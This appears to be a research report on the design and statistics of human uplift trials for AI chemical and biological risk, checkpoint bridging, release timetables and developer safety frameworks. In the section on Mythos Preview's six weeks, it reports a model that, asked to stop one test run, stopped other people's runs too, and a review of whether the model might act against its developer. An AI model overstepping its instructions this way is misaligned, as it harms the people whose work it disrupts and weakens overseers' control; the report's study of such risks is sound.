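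This imprecision matters more when the trial result is close to a threshold. Based on the line from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the final Mythos Preview would have needed a VCT score about 0.10 higher than the trial checkpoint's to reach Anthropic's mark of 1.8 failures. If that line is approximately right, even a rough bridging comparison could suggest that such a large gain is unlikely.

For Opus 4.5, however, Anthropic had set the threshold at 4.5 failures, and Mythos Preview's result of 4.3 would have been just below it. By the same line, that difference of 0.2 failures corresponds to less than 0.01 on the VCT, while even the question-by-question comparison in the earlier 300-question example left an uncertainty of 0.05 in either direction. So a bridging comparison can help rule out a large change, but it can't settle a close decision.

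### What readers need to check the comparison

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed after consulting 23 experts, includes a criterion on model versions. It is one of 28 criteria, each scored as a full point, half a point or nothing. To earn half a point, a developer must state which versions it tested, whether any was identical to the deployed model, and whether the full safeguards were on. To earn the full point, a developer that tested only earlier or alternative versions must also estimate how their capability differs from the deployed model's.

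McCaslin and colleagues suggest testing both versions on an unsaturated benchmark, or describing the differences in training and their likely effects. Because no established method exists, they accept a brief description in words. Anthropic's sentence about Mythos Preview would probably meet this part of the criterion, and even its footnote about Mythos 5 might, although neither gives readers a number to check. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues wrote this first version for automated tests and do not consider it sufficient for human uplift studies.

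To judge whether a trial result carries over to the final model, readers would need the following:

- which checkpoint the participants used, and which version produced each published test score
- both versions' scores on the same tests, with the number of questions and attempts and the uncertainty in the difference
- the safeguards setting for each version, and how often it refused
- the largest gap that the developer had decided in advance to accept
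- any evidence that scores on these tests track how well people do on the trial's task

Publishing these details should rarely compromise security, because nobody could learn how to make a virus from two scores on a virology test. If a test is sensitive, STREAM lets the developer show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement instead. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had already run its automated tests on several snapshots, so it could have shown the comparison by adding a column to its results.

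## How precise can a small, quick trial be?

A bridging comparison can be no more certain than the human trial it relies on, and most of those trials are small. Vaccaro and colleagues report that in Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, even the 1.7-fold uplift from Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant. With only 8 to 10 people in each group, a large difference can be hard to distinguish from chance.

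### What a small trial can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real uplift of a given size. The smallest detectable difference is the smallest uplift that a trial would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. The trial may still detect a smaller uplift, but less often.

Both depend on how much people's scores differ when they use the same tools. The usual measure is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the group's average. If one group's average is 1.4 standard deviations above another's, a typical member of the higher group scores higher than about 92% of the lower group.

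With groups of n₁ and n₂ people, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the averages by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) standard deviations. This quantity is the standard error. In the usual two-sided 5% test, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar in 80% of trials, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.8 in total:

*Smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) standard deviations*

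| Comparison | People | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and internet only, chemistry | 7 and 3 | 1.9 |
| Mythos Preview and internet only, virology | 12 and 6 | 1.4 |
| Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, virology | 12 and 10 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 and internet only, experts or students | 25 and 25 | 0.8 |

The formula is slightly optimistic for very small groups. An exact calculation for 12 and 6 people gives about 1.5 instead of 1.4.

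The smallest detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two versions of a model would take about 175 people in each group. Anthropic reports that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group, but says only that they did better "on average" than people with Opus 4.6. Those were different models, released two months apart. Two checkpoints of one model will usually differ less, so a trial with a dozen people per group can rarely rank them.

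Significant results from a low-powered trial also tend to overstate the uplift. With groups of 12 and 6 people, the measured difference must be about one standard deviation to count as significant. If the true uplift is half a standard deviation, the trial has only about a one-in-six chance of detecting it, and when it does, the measured uplift will be at least about twice the true uplift.

Success rates need larger groups still. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model, and p is their average, the number of people needed in each arm is:

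*n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

A trial needs about 76 people per arm to distinguish a 5% success rate from a 20% one, and about 435 to distinguish 5% from 10%. The Boston laboratory trial was about large enough for the first comparison. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given how few people in its control arm succeeded, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success.

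Even if nobody in a small trial succeeds, the true success rate could be well above zero. None of the 12 people using Mythos Preview wrote a protocol free of critical failures. But if 22% of such people could do so, a group of 12 would still contain none about one time in twenty, so the count alone rules out only rates above 22%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 people without a single success. The failure counts add some reassurance here, because even the best protocol had two critical failures.

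Like OpenAI, Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. They ask for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. Using 95% power changes the 2.8 in the first formula to 3.6 and increases the number of participants needed by about two-thirds.

### "No significant difference" is not "no difference"

In the 2025 planning trial, the uplift from Opus 4 was statistically significant and the uplift from Sonnet 4 was not. Sonnet 4 may still have given some uplift, because a trial of that size would often miss a real effect. The two results also don't show that Opus 4 helped more than Sonnet 4. Showing that would require testing the difference between the two models, rather than testing each against the control arm.

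To support a claim that uplift is small, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests. Before the trial, the researchers choose a margin, the largest uplift they are willing to accept. Afterwards they may call the uplift acceptably small only if the whole confidence interval lies within the margin. The standard version uses a 90% interval, because it combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Here are four invented results with a margin of 10 points on a 100-point rubric:

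| Measured uplift | 90% interval | Significant? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | −4 to 8 | No | Any uplift is below the margin |
| 2 points | −12 to 16 | No | Inconclusive |
| 6 points | 3 to 9 | Yes | Real uplift, but below the margin |
| 18 points | 11 to 25 | Yes | Uplift above the margin |

The first two trials measured the same uplift, and both could report "no significant difference", but only the first supports a claim of safety.

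The conclusion also depends on the margin, which is the smallest effect worth worrying about. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example. In the Boston trial, the model arm's success rate on the main outcome was 0.79 times the control arm's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval excludes a fivefold increase, so the result is reassuring by that standard. It would be inconclusive with a twofold margin, which falls inside the interval.

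A developer worried only about misuse can ignore the lower end of the interval, which makes the test somewhat easier to pass. Even so, a trial with 12 people in one arm and 6 in the other could reliably rule out only uplift above about 1.2 standard deviations, and only if the true uplift were zero. Ruling out uplift above half a standard deviation would require about 50 people per arm.

Any particular margin is hard to justify. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a study of how much chatbots change people's minds, sets 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect it should be able to detect, but acknowledges having "no scientific justification for this number".

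*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes a much larger pre-release trial, for which Amazon set a margin in advance. The 527 participants had little or no relevant training and spent one or two days planning a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Amazon counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for people who had the model from the start and for people who used it to revise a plan they had already written. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Greater statistical power cannot explain this, because the radiological part of the trial had the fewest people. Amazon then added training and filters against this kind of help and reported that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a follow-up test.

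Amazon's rule is designed to confirm uplift, so failing to meet it does not show that uplift is below 10%. The measured uplift could be 12% but not statistically significant, or 5% with an interval that reaches 15%. The finding of no material uplift for biological weapons is therefore weaker than it would be if the trial had passed an equivalence test.

Amazon also tested many scores and used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. In the biology part, 49 people had the model from the start and 90 planned without it, so the smallest detectable difference is about 0.5 standard deviations for a single comparison and would be about 0.7 with the correction for 20 comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such strict corrections can hide real risks, and they want researchers to report both corrected and uncorrected results. But if a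 model gave no uplift, a developer that acted on every result that was significant before correction would get about one false alarm in every 20 comparisons.

### Learning more from each participant

Large trials are slow to set up even when the task is short. Amazon invited more than 7,000 people to find the 527 participants for its trial. A developer without time for this can try to reduce the variation in scores instead. Halving the standard deviation improves precision as much as quadrupling the number of participants.

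Grading in more detail can make a small trial more precise. A rubric with many points records partial progress that a pass/fail grade would miss. Extra graders also help, because their errors partly cancel out. In Amazon's trial, each plan received four to six blind expert ratings.

Detailed records can make a very small trial more informative. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine three-day procedure with harmless materials. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 finished, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. But the daily records show that five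 of the six failures came on the second day, so researchers can see where help matters most.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should aim for this kind of description and give up on formal significance tests, because people and settings vary too much. Description is a sensible aim with ten volunteers, but a developer deciding whether uplift exceeds a threshold still needs an estimate and some idea of how wrong it could be.

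Finer scores also have a weakness, since partial progress may not bring anyone closer to causing harm. A plan that earns 90% of the points can still fail completely. In the Boston trial, participants with the model got further at nearly every step but did not finish more often.

Another option is to recruit experts, who are likely to vary less than a mixed group of novices. Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues sometimes chose a more selective group to reduce variation or dropout. But if the threshold concerns novices, a trial of experts measures uplift for the wrong people. Experts are also scarce, so the trial may lose more precision by having fewer participants than it gains from their similarity. The chemistry trial of Mythos 5 was so small that even a much lower standard deviation would have left it imprecise.

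Testing participants' skill before the trial can remove some of the remaining variation. If the test explains a share R² of the variation in final scores, the smallest detectable difference is multiplied by √(1 − R²). In the persuasion study, the researchers expected to explain half the variation this way, which would reduce the detectable difference by about 30%, but they still needed 500 people per group. In a trial with a dozen people per arm, the gain is less certain because researchers can barely estimate how well the first test predicts the final score.

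Researchers can also use each person as their own control, as Meta did in its hacking study. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of programmers fixing security flaws, uses this design and reports a calculation that 60 people are enough to detect a medium effect. With separate groups, the formula above gives about 126 people in total to detect a medium effect, usually defined as half a standard deviation.

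More tasks per person help only up to a point, because people differ in how much they gain from a model. Suppose n people each do k pairs of tasks, one of each pair with the model and one without. If a is the standard deviation of the true uplift between people, and b is the random variation in a single pair, then:

*Standard error of the average uplift = √(a²/n + b²/(n × k))*

With ten people, a = 10 points and b = 40 points, the standard error is 13 points if each person does one pair of tasks. It falls to 4.5 points with sixteen pairs each, but adding more tasks can't bring it below 3.2. We can therefore learn a lot about the ten people from the many answers Zhang and colleagues collected, but less about novices in general.

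In Amazon's trial, as in Meta's study, practice can be mistaken for uplift. One group planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement may come from the extra day. For at least one type of attack, the effects on new plans and on revised plans were both significant but in opposite directions. A trial in which people revise old work may therefore poorly predict the effect of having the model from the start.

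*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) suggests getting around the shortage of participants by simulating them with models. In its example, a study of 100 people has about a 52% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and cheaply adding simulated participants makes detection almost certain. In an uplift trial, this would give a precise estimate for simulated novices. If they use a model more skillfully than real novices do, the estimate will be wrong for real novices, and adding thousands more simulated ones will not correct it.

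### Borrowing from other trials

A trial of several models can use fewer participants by comparing every model with the same control arm. Anthropic compared its Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 groups with the same six biologists. Because every measurement of uplift depends on the shared control arm, it should ideally be larger than each of the others, by a factor of about 1.4 when there are two model arms. Anthropic's control arm was the smallest of the human groups. If those six biologists happened to be unusually weak, both models would look more helpful than they were.

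A developer can also reuse a control arm from an earlier trial. Adding the 11 controls from the Opus 4.5 trial to the six in the Mythos Preview trial would reduce the smallest detectable difference from 1.4 to about 1.1 standard deviations without recruiting anyone new.

The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have given people more time to think between sessions. If the extra day prevented one critical failure per protocol for the 11 of 17 control participants who had it, the combined control arm would average about 0.65 fewer failures than it should, and the trial would understate the uplift from Mythos Preview by the same amount. Adding more people from the earlier trial would make the result look more precise but increase this bias.

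Comparing each model with its own control arm avoids the problem if the extra day helped everyone equally. The comparison between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview then depends on four small groups, each subject to chance. The smallest detectable difference is 2.8 × √(1/12 + 1/6 + 1/10 + 1/11), or about 1.9 standard deviations, compared with 1.2 for the two models that Anthropic tested side by side. Some researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues want standard control conditions, which would make it safer to reuse a control arm, but the internet and people's skills would still change between trials.

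Bayesian methods offer a more gradual way to use old evidence. They start from an estimate based on what researchers already know and update it with new data. One such method combined the results of the five Boston tasks and gave an 85.5% probability that the models helped on a typical task of this kind, although no single task had shown a significant effect in the main analysis. Combining the data is fairly safe here because they all came from the same people in the same laboratory.

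Combining trials of different models is riskier. Suppose a trial of an old model found an uplift of 10 points with a standard error of 5, and a smaller trial of its successor finds 20 points with a standard error of 10. Weighting each result by its precision gives 12 points with a standard error of 4.5. The new trial counts for only a fifth of this estimate, so if the new model is twice as helpful, the estimate misses most of the increase the developer was looking for.

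The developer can allow for this by assuming the true uplift differs between models, say with a standard deviation of 10 points. The combined estimate then rises to about 16 points with a standard error of 7.5, which is only modestly more precise than the new trial alone. Two or three past trials provide little evidence for choosing 10 points rather than 5 or 20, and the combined estimate and its standard error depend heavily on that choice.

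Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to learn how uplift changes with benchmark scores. A developer could then forecast the uplift from a minor update and run human trials only as spot checks or when the forecast crosses a threshold. Forecasting would be quick, but it needs many comparable trials. Of the nine public evaluations they list, four had no stated sample size, and the data had been shared for only one.

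### Stopping early

A trial can also finish sooner if the researchers check the data partway through and stop once the result is clear. Each check adds a chance of mistaking luck for a real effect, so five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% level raise the risk of a false alarm to about 14%. Researchers can prevent this by setting a stricter threshold in advance. With two checks, requiring a p-value below about 0.029 each time keeps the overall risk at 5%.

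Such a rule is most useful when participants start in waves. In a three-day planning trial, everyone may finish at once, so the rule could shorten only the grading. In the Boston trial, everyone started together and the decisive tasks came late, so an early check would have found few successes to compare.

Stopping a trial early tends to exaggerate the uplift, because researchers are more likely to stop when luck has pushed the result upwards. This matters less if the developer would add the same safeguards for any uplift above its margin. Stopping because no uplift has appeared is harder to defend, since having fewer participants widens the confidence interval and weakens the developer's case that the model is safe.

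## How do trials fit the timetable of a release decision?

Even a small trial takes weeks, but the developer needs the model for only part of that time. It can write the task, get ethical approval and recruit participants while the model is still in training. Once a checkpoint exists, the developer has to set up access, run the task, grade the work and analyze the results. The durations below are invented, except for the eight weeks of laboratory work, which match the Boston trial.

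| Step | Needs the checkpoint first? | Planning trial | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, rubric and ethical approval | No | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Recruitment and screening | No | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Setting up and checking access | Yes | 1 week | 1 week |
| Task | Yes | 1 week | 8 weeks |
| Grading | Yes | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Analysis and internal review | Yes | 1 week | 3 weeks |
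| Total | | 12 weeks | 28 weeks |
| From checkpoint to result | | 5 weeks | 14 weeks |

A developer that prepares early therefore waits five weeks instead of 12 for the planning trial, and 14 weeks instead of 28 for the laboratory trial. More graders would shorten the wait a little further, but participants still need eight weeks in the laboratory.

New models now arrive at about the same pace. Anthropic announced its most capable models of 2026 on April 7, June 9 and September 1, nine and twelve weeks apart, and another in November. It also released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 between the first two dates. At OpenAI, GPT-5.5 was still in pre-release testing in early April, GPT-5.6 had reached customers by July, and ChatGPT received a new version of GPT-5.6 in August. At this pace, a planning trial can finish while its model is still the newest, but a laboratory trial usually can't.

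Publishing a trial's results takes even longer. Anthropic released Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in the eight months between the start of the Boston trial in June 2025 and the publication of its results. A developer that runs its own trial can act on the results before anyone writes them up, so the delay before a decision would be shorter.

### The six weeks of Mythos Preview

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from wide internal use for 24 hours because early signs during training suggested that it would be very capable. The company had not done this with any earlier model. Staff ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, mainly to check whether the model might act against the company from inside the company's systems. They found no evidence of coherent harmful goals, and research leaders reviewed the staff's recommendation before lifting the block. The first early version became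 available for internal use on February 24.

The table shows what a trial could have contributed to each later decision, assuming participants did not get the model before Anthropic's staff did.

| Date (2026) | Weeks since internal release | Decision | Trial results available |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 24 | 0 | Wide internal use of an early version | None |
| Before April 7 | Up to 6 | Early versions go to some outside pilot users | None, or only partial |
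| April 7 | 6 | Selected partners get the model for cyber defense | Planning trials on an earlier checkpoint |
| June 9 | 15 | General release of Fable 5, a newer model with safeguards | The same trials, plus trials on an earlier checkpoint of Mythos 5 |

The hypothetical planning trial could have been completed in six weeks if the checkpoint had been ready by March 3. The hypothetical laboratory trial, started on February 24, would have produced a result on June 2, eight weeks after partners received the model and one week before the general release of its successor.

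Waiting for a later checkpoint could make a trial more representative, because Anthropic kept changing the model. Staff saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single test run, and it stopped similar runs belonging to everyone else. Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response to such behavior. However, each week of waiting left one week less to run the trial.

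Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its hacking skills, and the biology trials did not decide who got access. Anthropic states that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. It also applied the same protections against known biological weapons that it had used for earlier models. The trials did inform Anthropic's judgment, made with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel weapons would remain low even if everyone had access.

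Anthropic later concluded that the short window for the 24-hour review had encouraged staff to look for the most blatant failures. The most worrying behavior emerged only afterwards, during monitored internal use. One lesson Anthropic drew was to rehearse the tests on an even earlier snapshot, which would also work for an uplift trial. A few volunteers could use an early checkpoint to find broken tools and unclear instructions, and the main group could then start on a later one without losing days to these problems.

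### What the safety frameworks require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, does not require an uplift trial before a release. It commits Anthropic to "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk but does not specify which tests to run. Under the policy, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", so the company decides whether a new version counts.

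The rule for models used only inside the company is narrower. If Anthropic determines that such a model poses significantly greater risks from misaligned behavior or automated research than those it has already analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Greater help with biological weapons does not trigger this deadline. This is partly reasonable because few people can use an internal model, but a thief could take the model before its release, and theft is one of the dangers the policy is meant to address.

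Earlier versions set a fixed schedule for retesting. At first, Anthropic had to repeat its full assessment after three months of post-training improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute measures the scale of training, counting both computing power and the efficiency of training methods. If a developer uses three times the computing power and trains three times as efficiently, effective compute rises ninefold.

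The first policy also required tests to show that a model would stay below a threshold even with six times the effective compute. A reliable safety margin would largely solve the problem of early checkpoints, because the result would already allow for some further training. But Anthropic found that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence, and in one area it had not designed its tests to establish one. In October 2024 it replaced the requirement with informal estimates of how much difference further progress would make.

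Anthropic extended its interval for retesting a model from three months to six. One round of tests had finished three days late, and Anthropic thought the extra days had made the tests better. The company had found that a three-month schedule led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several attempts. The current policy has no fixed interval for retesting a model.

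At Anthropic, experts write the assessment, other staff criticize it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it and make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the decision only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the risk.

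OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, relies first on automated tests that can run often. Slower studies, which may include laboratory work, are used to check their results. A model with "High" capability in a tracked area, such as biology, needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. The framework covers new frontier models, smaller updates that turn out unexpectedly capable, and changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model if they make the earlier assessment out of date. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

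Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, uses "early warning" tests. Their alert thresholds are set below the critical capability levels to allow for improvement in the model before the next test. If a model reaches one of those levels, the company must review a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before an external launch. An internal governance body decides whether the argument is good enough. The framework does not make every release wait for a human trial.

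### From thresholds to overall risk

Until February 2026, the main question for each new Claude model was which set of protections it needed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic described its tests as able to "rule in" or "rule out" a capability threshold. A trial that could not rule out a threshold directly affected the choice of protections, as with Opus 4.

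Version 3 of the policy, which took effect that month, still requires Anthropic to address the thresholds. But it places more weight on Risk Reports, which cover all of the company's public models together every three to six months. In these reports, Anthropic considers capabilities, possible attackers and safeguards to judge the overall risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. The first report appeared in February 2026, and the next in August, covering the situation as of July 15. Anthropic published system cards for at least five new models between the two reports.

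Anthropic argues that the total danger depends on all developers. It says that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, gives the new version a mixed verdict in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It values the added transparency and prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. But it cautions that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose, and that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the new version broke promises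 that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

With this change, a missing or unclear result from an uplift trial no longer leads as directly to a particular set of protections, so it puts less pressure on the developer. The benefit is that a laboratory trial too slow for any one release could still be ready for the next Risk Report.

### Coping with a late result

To fit a trial in before release, Anthropic usually starts early on an unfinished model, as it did with Mythos Preview. Further training can make the result out of date before the release, and a bridging comparison between the tested model and the later one only partly solves this problem.

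A developer can also rely on an uplift trial of an earlier model. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran only automated tests of chemical and biological risk, with no red teaming or uplift trial, because it judged Mythos 5 stronger in this area. This saves weeks, and the reasoning is sound if Mythos 5 is stronger. But Opus 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some.

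Mythos 5 did outperform Opus 5 on one test of longer work. Anthropic gave each model eight earlier reports on the RNA design task, with their scores, and up to 24 hours of tool use to improve on them. Opus 5 scored slightly lower on all but one measure. A small gap over eight attempts per model adds little to Anthropic's other evidence for its ranking. The weakness of this approach is that the developer has to know how useful the new model is before it can decide that a trial to measure that is unnecessary.

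A standing pool of participants would let a trial start as soon as a checkpoint is ready. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, has something similar for the RNA task, which it has given to 57 people since 2018. Anthropic can immediately compare any new model with those people's results. They are not a control arm for an uplift trial, though, because nobody did the task with the new model's help.

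The main difficulty with a pool is that people learn from earlier trials. Two experts who had tested Opus 4.6 raised their feasibility ratings when they worked on the same scenario with Mythos Preview. The newer model may have been better, or the experts may have improved their plans on a second try. A developer can avoid this problem by using each person only once. If it ran a trial every nine weeks with 18 people, the total in the control and Mythos Preview arms of the virology trial, it would need about 108 new people a year. Finding that many biologists with doctorates seems manageable, but finding that many world-leading specialists does not, since there may be only a few hundred of them.

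In May 2025, one internal team at Anthropic reported on Opus 4's capabilities, and another criticized the report. The evidence didn't settle whether the model had crossed the threshold for stronger safeguards, so Anthropic released it with them as a "precautionary, provisional action". Sonnet 4, launched at the same time, kept the lower level of safeguards because its improvements were more modest. Anthropic still needed evidence to decide whether there was enough doubt about each model to justify the precaution.

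This approach makes a late result much less dangerous, but it also restricts legitimate users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. A provisional measure can also become permanent. By 2026, Anthropic was treating even Sonnet 4.6, from its less capable line of models, as if it had CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic also says it may examine a threshold in less detail once the matching protections are in place. Developers then have less reason to run the trial that could show whether the protections are necessary.

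Releasing a model in stages gives researchers more time to run trials while fewer people have access. Fifteen weeks passed between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the general release of Fable 5, slightly longer than the hypothetical laboratory trial would take. The timing of access can also differ by subject. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, vetted life scientists could apply for access with fewer biology restrictions, while the equivalent program for cybersecurity was to follow.

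But a staged release helps with a late result only if the developer waits for that result before starting the next stage. Anthropic improved the safeguards over several months and released Fable 5 once it considered them "robust enough for a general release". It did not make the release depend on a further uplift trial of Mythos Preview. Fable 5 was also a different model, so a long trial started in February would have tested a predecessor. Such a trial is more useful if the developer later releases to the public the same model that the first partners used.

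The simplest response is to delay the release. In its policy, Anthropic firmly promises to do so only for models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its competitors have strong protections. The company can still choose to pause in other cases. It held Mythos Preview for 24 hours, but that is far too short for a human trial.

Delay hurts developers because models are replaced so quickly. If a successor arrives after nine weeks, a five-week wait uses up more than half of the model's time as the company's best. Anthropic's argument about competitors also applies here, because delay does little for public safety if another developer releases an equally capable model with weaker protections in the meantime. That argument is weaker when the developer has a clear lead, because attackers then have no equivalent model to use.

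### Should a trial hold up a release?

Supporters of a strict rule can point out that developers tend to stop running optional trials, as Anthropic did with controlled trials after Mythos 5. If release required a trial, developers would have a strong reason to prepare tasks and recruit people months ahead. They would also have to look at the result before customers depended on the product and it became harder to withdraw.

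The case for delaying release until trial results are in is strongest for models that anyone can download, such as Reflection AI's Beam. If a model runs only on the developer's servers and a worrying result arrives five weeks after release, the developer can add safeguards or restrict access. An attacker may already have obtained useful answers, but the exposure is limited to those five weeks. A developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and users can remove the trained refusals. A result that arrives after such a release can still support a public warning, but it comes too late to reduce access to the model.

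Opponents of requiring a trial before release can cite Anthropic's experience with its three-month schedule. A hard deadline may lead developers to choose a quick planning trial with a dozen people over a more informative laboratory trial. Passing the small trial might then make an unsafe release look justified. The requirement can also delay a useful model even when the developer would apply the same safeguards whatever the result.

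Periodic reports allow slower and larger studies. A laboratory trial that takes 14 weeks from checkpoint to result fits a six-month reporting cycle but not a three-month one. A report may still come late for an individual model. The August Risk Report appeared about two months after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By the time a report includes a laboratory result, the model tested might be two generations old. Such a result would be more useful for judging whether planning trials and automated tests predict what people can do in a laboratory than for deciding on the newest release.

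The two positions are compatible if the trial's results determine when safeguards are relaxed, not when the model is released. A developer could release a hosted model on time with strong safeguards and relax them only after a trial supports doing so. Anthropic's loosening of Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026 would have been a natural occasion for such a trial. The model had been public for about two months, which was enough time for a planning trial of the final version, and waiting a few more weeks would not have delayed a launch. This approach doesn't work for downloadable models, because the developer cannot keep the safeguards in place after release, so the trial would have to happen before it.

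## What access do outside and government testers get?

Developers have run or commissioned every controlled trial of an unreleased model described so far. They also decide whether to release the model, and they would lose time and customers if a trial produced a worrying result. An outside body does not have that conflict of interest, but it cannot run a trial unless the developer gives it access to the model.

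### What a human trial needs from the developer

Lending a model for automated tests is fairly simple. A few specialists connect their software to it, run the tests and give up their access, as SecureBio did after a week with GPT-5.5. A human trial requires much more. The times in this table come from the invented timetable in the previous section. They cover only the set-up and the task, because graders don't need the model.

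| What the developer provides | Automated tests | Human trial |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the model | Days | About 2 weeks for a planning trial, 9 for a laboratory trial |
| Accounts | A few, for the testers' own staff | One for each person in the model arm, often dozens |
| Version | Can change between tests if the testers record it | One frozen checkpoint throughout |
| Logs | The testing software keeps them | Every conversation, matched to a participant |
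| Permission to publish | Scores and examples | Scores, and some account of what people managed to do |

In its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, SecureBio asks for one version as close as possible to the deployed product, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for a version with neither safety filters nor safety training, to find out what the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards. Automated tests can cover both versions within days, but a human trial needs a separate group of participants for each, so an outside body with a short period of access would probably have to choose one.

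Researchers need the conversation logs to find out how participants used the model and whether it refused, and the developer wants to monitor the conversations for misuse. But participants describe the task in their questions, so a developer that reads them learns most of the task and could train the next model to do well or badly on it. SecureBio guards against this in its automated tests by forbidding developers to train on them, withholding some tasks and reporting only summary scores. In a human trial, the questions pass through the developer's servers, so a contract has to specify who may read them and when.

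SecureBio controls the analysis and text of its public reports. Developers see a draft and can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavorable. SecureBio withholds dangerous details and says whether the omissions affect its conclusions. It also states which model versions it had access to and for how long. An outside body running a human trial would need to agree on these terms with the developer before recruiting anyone, since a veto at the end would waste months of work.

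Outside testers also need funding. With perfect attendance, the 153 people in the Boston trial would have spent nearly 24,000 hours in the laboratory. At an assumed $25 an hour, their time alone would cost about $600,000. SecureBio accepts developers' money for the running costs of some assessments, but it discloses this and never lets the funding depend on the result. A human trial costs more than these assessments, so it makes an outside body more dependent on the developer unless a government or charity pays.

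### Every participant is a possible leak

Participants can leak commercial secrets, such as the model's existence, what it can do and when it might be released. They can also leak hazardous material that the trial may produce, such as a transcript in which a model without refusals helps somebody improve a plan for a weapon. Participants also keep whatever they learned from the model.

Giving more people access to the model makes a trial more precise but also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance of leaking something, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 3% with three testers, the number of biologists SecureBio used for its conversations with GPT-5.5. It is 11% with 12 people, as in the virology trial of Mythos Preview, and would be 54% with the 77 people in Boston's model arm. The 1% is invented, but the pattern holds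 for any similar figure. Making both arms of the Mythos Preview trial four times as large would halve the smallest difference it could detect, but would raise the chance of a leak from 11% to 38%.

Giving many participants access to an unreleased model is a real drawback for developers, though they have accepted it in their own trials. Amazon recruited 527 people with little or no relevant training for its pre-release trial. Developers have also given outsiders models without safety filters. The Boston researchers got theirs with the safety classifiers switched off, although this was an easier request because the models were already on the market. No publicly reported trial has had an outside body test an unreleased model with many participants.

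Anthropic's experience with contractors shows how badly large-scale access can go. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) reports, based on the company's August Risk Report, that its classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where it collects human feedback from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors vetted them. Many of those vendors could not have stopped even the less skilled attackers that CB-1 describes, and Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have been hired.

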